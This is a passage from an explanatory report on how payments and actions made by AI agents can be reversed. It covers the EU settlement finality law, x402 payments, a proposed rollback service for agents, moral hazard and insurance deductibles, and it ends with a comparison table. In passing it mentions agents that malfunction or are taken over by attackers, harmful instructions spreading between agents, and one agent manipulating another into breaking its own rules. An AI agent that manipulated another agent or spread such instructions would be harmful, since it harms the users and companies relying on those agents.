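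If the manufacturer's agent makes the same mistake when dealing with the supplier's agent, the protection for individuals does not apply. The ordinary law of mistake and the companies' contract apply instead, unless the companies have agreed a checking procedure. The parties may not contract out of the protection for individuals, but they can design their own checking procedure. Repeating the order back can therefore help both to catch errors and to establish who bears the loss.

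### Reversals that the law forbids

Some payment systems need finality because reversing one payment could make it impossible to complete many others. Suppose three banks settle the day's payments together. Bank A owes B €100 million, B owes C €90 million and C owes A €95 million. Instead of sending all three payments, they settle the differences:

| | Normal settlement | After removing A's payment to B |
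|---|---|---|
| Bank A | Pays €5 million | Receives €95 million |
| Bank B | Receives €10 million | Pays €90 million |
| Bank C | Pays €5 million | Pays €5 million |

If A became insolvent and a court reversed its payment to B, B would suddenly have to find €90 million. B might then fail too and leave C unpaid, which would be a financial version of the domino effect.

The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 prevents this in the payment and securities systems it covers. A payment order that entered the system before insolvency proceedings began generally remains binding, and insolvency law cannot unwind a completed calculation like the one in the table. The system's rules also set a moment after which no one may revoke an order.

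The directive still allows compensation. According to its preamble, a party may claim money back, for example after fraud or a technical error, as long as this does not revoke the original order or unwind the calculation. A court can order a new payment in the opposite direction, similar to a compensating transaction in a saga, but the person seeking repayment bears the risk that the recipient has spent the money.

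Unlike settlement under the directive, an x402 payment is final because of the technology. No one can reverse the transfer once it is final, but the recipient may have no legal right to keep the money. A court that can identify the recipient and has jurisdiction over it can still order repayment.

### A rollback service for agents

None of these institutions was designed for large numbers of agents that make mistakes across many kinds of business. Chan and colleagues propose common rollback infrastructure for agents, with tools that undo or void actions and a way for people or agents to request this. It would extend existing powers, such as a bank's ability to void fraudulent transactions, to more areas.

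They see three benefits in reversals. Users could undo the actions of an agent that malfunctioned or was taken over by an attacker. The operator of a messaging service could withdraw harmful instructions before they spread between agents. Companies could also make deals they would otherwise consider too risky. For example, they could let their agents trade on the condition that a deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other into breaking its own rules.

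Chan and colleagues point out that merchants may resist because they cannot plan for orders that might be reversed. Suppose a supplier receives 100 orders a month and customers reverse 5% of them. If the reversals are independent, the supplier will usually see between one and nine a month and can allow for them in its prices. But if half its customers use the same agent, one faulty update could reverse 50 orders in a day, a risk that the 5% average doesn't show.

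Judging reversal requests also takes people or computing power. The exchanges' percentage limits are easy to apply because everyone can see the price, but they don't take into account why the error happened. A card dispute takes more work, and the Quoine case required two courts. A rollback service for agents would often have to settle questions more like the court's, such as whether an agent misunderstood its instructions or its owner simply regretted the purchase.

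Chan and colleagues' third concern is moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else bears the cost of their mistakes. Suppose an unsupervised agent makes a €20,000 mistake in 1% of its tasks. Reviewing each task costs €50 and lowers the error rate to 0.2%. The average cost per task is then:

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| The company bears its own losses | €200 | €40 + €50 = €90 |
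| Someone else bears all the losses | €0 | €50 |

Suppose reviewing an agent's work costs a company €50 per task and reduces the average loss from mistakes from €200 to €40. The company will review the work if it has to pay for those losses. If rollbacks are free, it saves €50 per task by stopping the reviews, and others bear the average loss of €200.

Chan and colleagues suggest insurance as a possible answer. A company could use the rollback service only if it paid a premium, a deductible (a fixed part of each loss) or a co-payment (a share of each loss). If p is the error rate without review, r the rate with review, c the cost of a review and D the deductible, the company will review its agent's work if

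(p − r) × D > c

With the figures above, the deductible has to be more than €50 / 0.008 = €6,250. A company with a €1,000 deductible would save money by skipping the reviews. An insurer could keep the deductible lower by charging less for supervised agents, but it would need a way to verify that they were supervised. It would also face the same danger as the merchants if a faulty update caused thousands of claims at once.

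Their proposal leaves open who would judge requests and when governments should require such a service. They argue that rollbacks can be useful even if few organisations adopt them. This is true of mistakes inside one company's systems, but reversing a booking still requires the carrier to take part or an institution with power over it. The existing arrangements and the proposals divide that power and the resulting losses as follows:

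| Arrangement | Who decides | Reversal window | What is restored | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card chargeback | The banks, then the card network | Often about 120 days | The payment | The seller, or its bank if the seller is insolvent |
| x402 "exact" payment | The seller | None that the buyer can enforce through x402 | Whatever the seller sends back | The buyer, unless the seller refunds |
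| Agentic Settlement Protocol, before capture (proposed) | The operator, or the buyer once the hold expires | Until capture | The full payment | The operator, if a late capture leaves the seller unpaid |
| Agentic Settlement Protocol, after capture (proposed) | The seller's system, or an arbiter after a challenge | At least 30 days for refunds by default; for example, 24 or 72 hours for a challenge | The amount the seller's rules or the arbiter allow | The seller, then the operator's fund |
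| Cancelled stock trade | The exchange, under published thresholds | Review generally starts within 30 minutes | Both sides of that trade, but not later trades | Whoever gained from the trade; if it stands, whoever made the error |
| Court case such as Quoine v B2C2 | Judges | Depends on the deadline for suing; this case took 34 months | Often money instead of the original asset | Whoever the court holds liable; here, Quoine |
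| US error rule for individuals | The customer, or a court if the seller objects | Prompt notice after discovering the error | The payment and the goods | Usually the seller |
| Payment system under EU finality law | Nobody can revoke the order; a court can order a new payment | Closes at the moment set by the system's rules | Nothing within the system | The payer, unless it recovers the money separately |
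| Rollback service for agents (proposed) | Not settled | Not settled | Whatever a tool or counterparty can undo | The user and an insurer, if insurance covers it |
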